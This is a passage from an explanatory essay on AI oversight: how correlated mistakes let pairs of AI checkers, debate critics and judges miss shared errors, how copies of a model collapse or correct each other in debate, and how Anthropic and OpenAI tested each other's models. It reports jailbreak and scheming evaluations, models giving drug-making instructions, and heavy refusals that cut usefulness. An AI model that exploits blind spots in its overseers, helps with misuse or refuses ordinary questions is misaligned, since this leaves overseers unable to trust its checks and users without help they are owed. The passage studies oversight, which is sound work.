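p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. With a correlation of 0.25, the second term is 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 3%, so both miss 5%. The most they can both miss is 10%, which happens when the weaker checker misses everything the better one misses.

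| Correlation between their mistakes | Errors both miss | Share of the better checker's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.67 (the highest possible here) | 10% | 0% |

The formula comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, who asked 15 openly available models to judge whether statements were true. The average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.25. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of the false statements. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false, and an overseer who took their agreement as confirmation would have accepted those too.

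Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a critic from a different family of models helped little. They also examined the models' internal activity with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect whether a model treats a statement as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

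The formula helps explain this, because shared misses depend on how often each checker is wrong as well as on how alike they are. In the example with miss rates of 10% and 20%, lowering the correlation by 0.1 cuts shared misses by only 1.2 percentage points. Replacing the weaker checker with one that also misses 10% cuts them by about 1.8 points, even if the correlation stays at 0.25. A more accurate critic may therefore reduce shared misses more than one that is less like the other checker.

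Overseers can catch some shared errors without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues paired each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. But this test finds only contradictions. Two models that consistently believe 61 is the bigger number would pass, and a shared misconception is likely to be consistent in this way.

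The problem may grow as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. So the judge in a debate may share the debaters' blind spots. DeepMind's solver, critic and judge all belonged to the Gemini 2.5 family, and an error common to all three could go unchallenged. A human judge would probably have different blind spots, though not necessarily fewer.

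Copies of a model are not completely redundant, however. A model's output is partly random, so one copy may make a mistake that another doesn't, and checking a solution is a different task from writing one. When the DeepMind team rewarded the critic only for saying whether a closely related model's solutions were right, it learned to do this reasonably well. It improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. In that experiment, the critic's main difficulty was convincing the judge, and its similarity to the solver mattered less.

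Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, studied copies that had no reason to oppose each other. Three copies of a model answered a multiple-choice question separately, then saw each other's answers and discussed them for three rounds. There was no judge, and the majority's final answer counted as the group's. Groups abandoned a correct majority answer in 253 of 6,925 discussions. The researchers calculated that keeping every group's first answer would have prevented 251 of these losses, but also 804 corrections of a wrong majority.

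So copies do correct each other, at least when one starts with a better answer or argument. But copies of some models were much too willing to give way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B changed their answers about equally often, but Llama's groups lost 8.5% of their correct majorities and Claude's lost 2.2%. These results concern cooperative discussion, and a critic rewarded for winning would have less reason to give way. No reward would help if all three copies held the same false belief.

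### Rivals with separate owners

Companies that compete to sell AI models have opposed interests that nobody had to design, and their staff bring different tools and suspicions to testing. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models, and both relaxed some of the safeguards around their models to allow this. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes the two assessments as simultaneous, and the companies published their findings together that August.

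OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models and published the results. The Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were generally worse than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. On questions meant to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time. This avoided many errors but made them less useful, and they were still often wrong when they did answer. In tests for scheming, Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, while Opus 4 did worse with reasoning turned on than off.

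Anthropic's tests found no serious misalignment in any of the models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The reasoning model o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

Neither company published only its rival's failures. OpenAI even pointed out that the Claude models did as well as o3 in one jailbreak test once OpenAI allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes. The companies were more even-handed than the volunteers on Birdwatch, but the setting was very different. Both had agreed to the exercise, and each knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models. That could have encouraged either fairness or restraint, and the published reports don't show which.

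The exercise did show some advantages of an independent tester. OpenAI noted that Anthropic's tests included scenarios outside OpenAI's usual range, such as whistleblowing. But OpenAI tried some attacks on Claude that its testers had originally developed against OpenAI's own models. Those attacks may miss Claude's weaknesses, so Claude's good results on them are weaker evidence than they seem. A tester with a separate owner may have different blind spots from the developer, but it can also know less about where to look for a model's weaknesses.

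The findings arrived too late to affect the release of the models they covered. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5, which it said was better in several of the areas Anthropic had criticised.

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had come close to a further round of testing each other's models. According to a summary by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), they and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to look for flaws and dangers in the models. Each company would have promised not to keep the other's data. The deal fell through "for unknown reasons", according to a news programme quoted in Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026). But OpenAI said that month that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according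 to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Ehsan suggests several reasons why companies might avoid such agreements. A tester learns where its rival's model fails, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from a rival would also be damaging evidence in court if the company released the model anyway and somebody was harmed. These are conjectures about companies in general, not an explanation of why this deal failed. But the last one raises a real difficulty for voluntary testing, because the prospect of liability that would make a company take a rival's warning seriously also gives it a good reason never to invite one.

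In a debate between copies, the developer can require the critic to take part and set the penalty for losing. No one had that power over Anthropic and OpenAI. Even the agreement they nearly signed covered only models already on sale, so neither company could have used it to warn the other about a dangerous model before its release.
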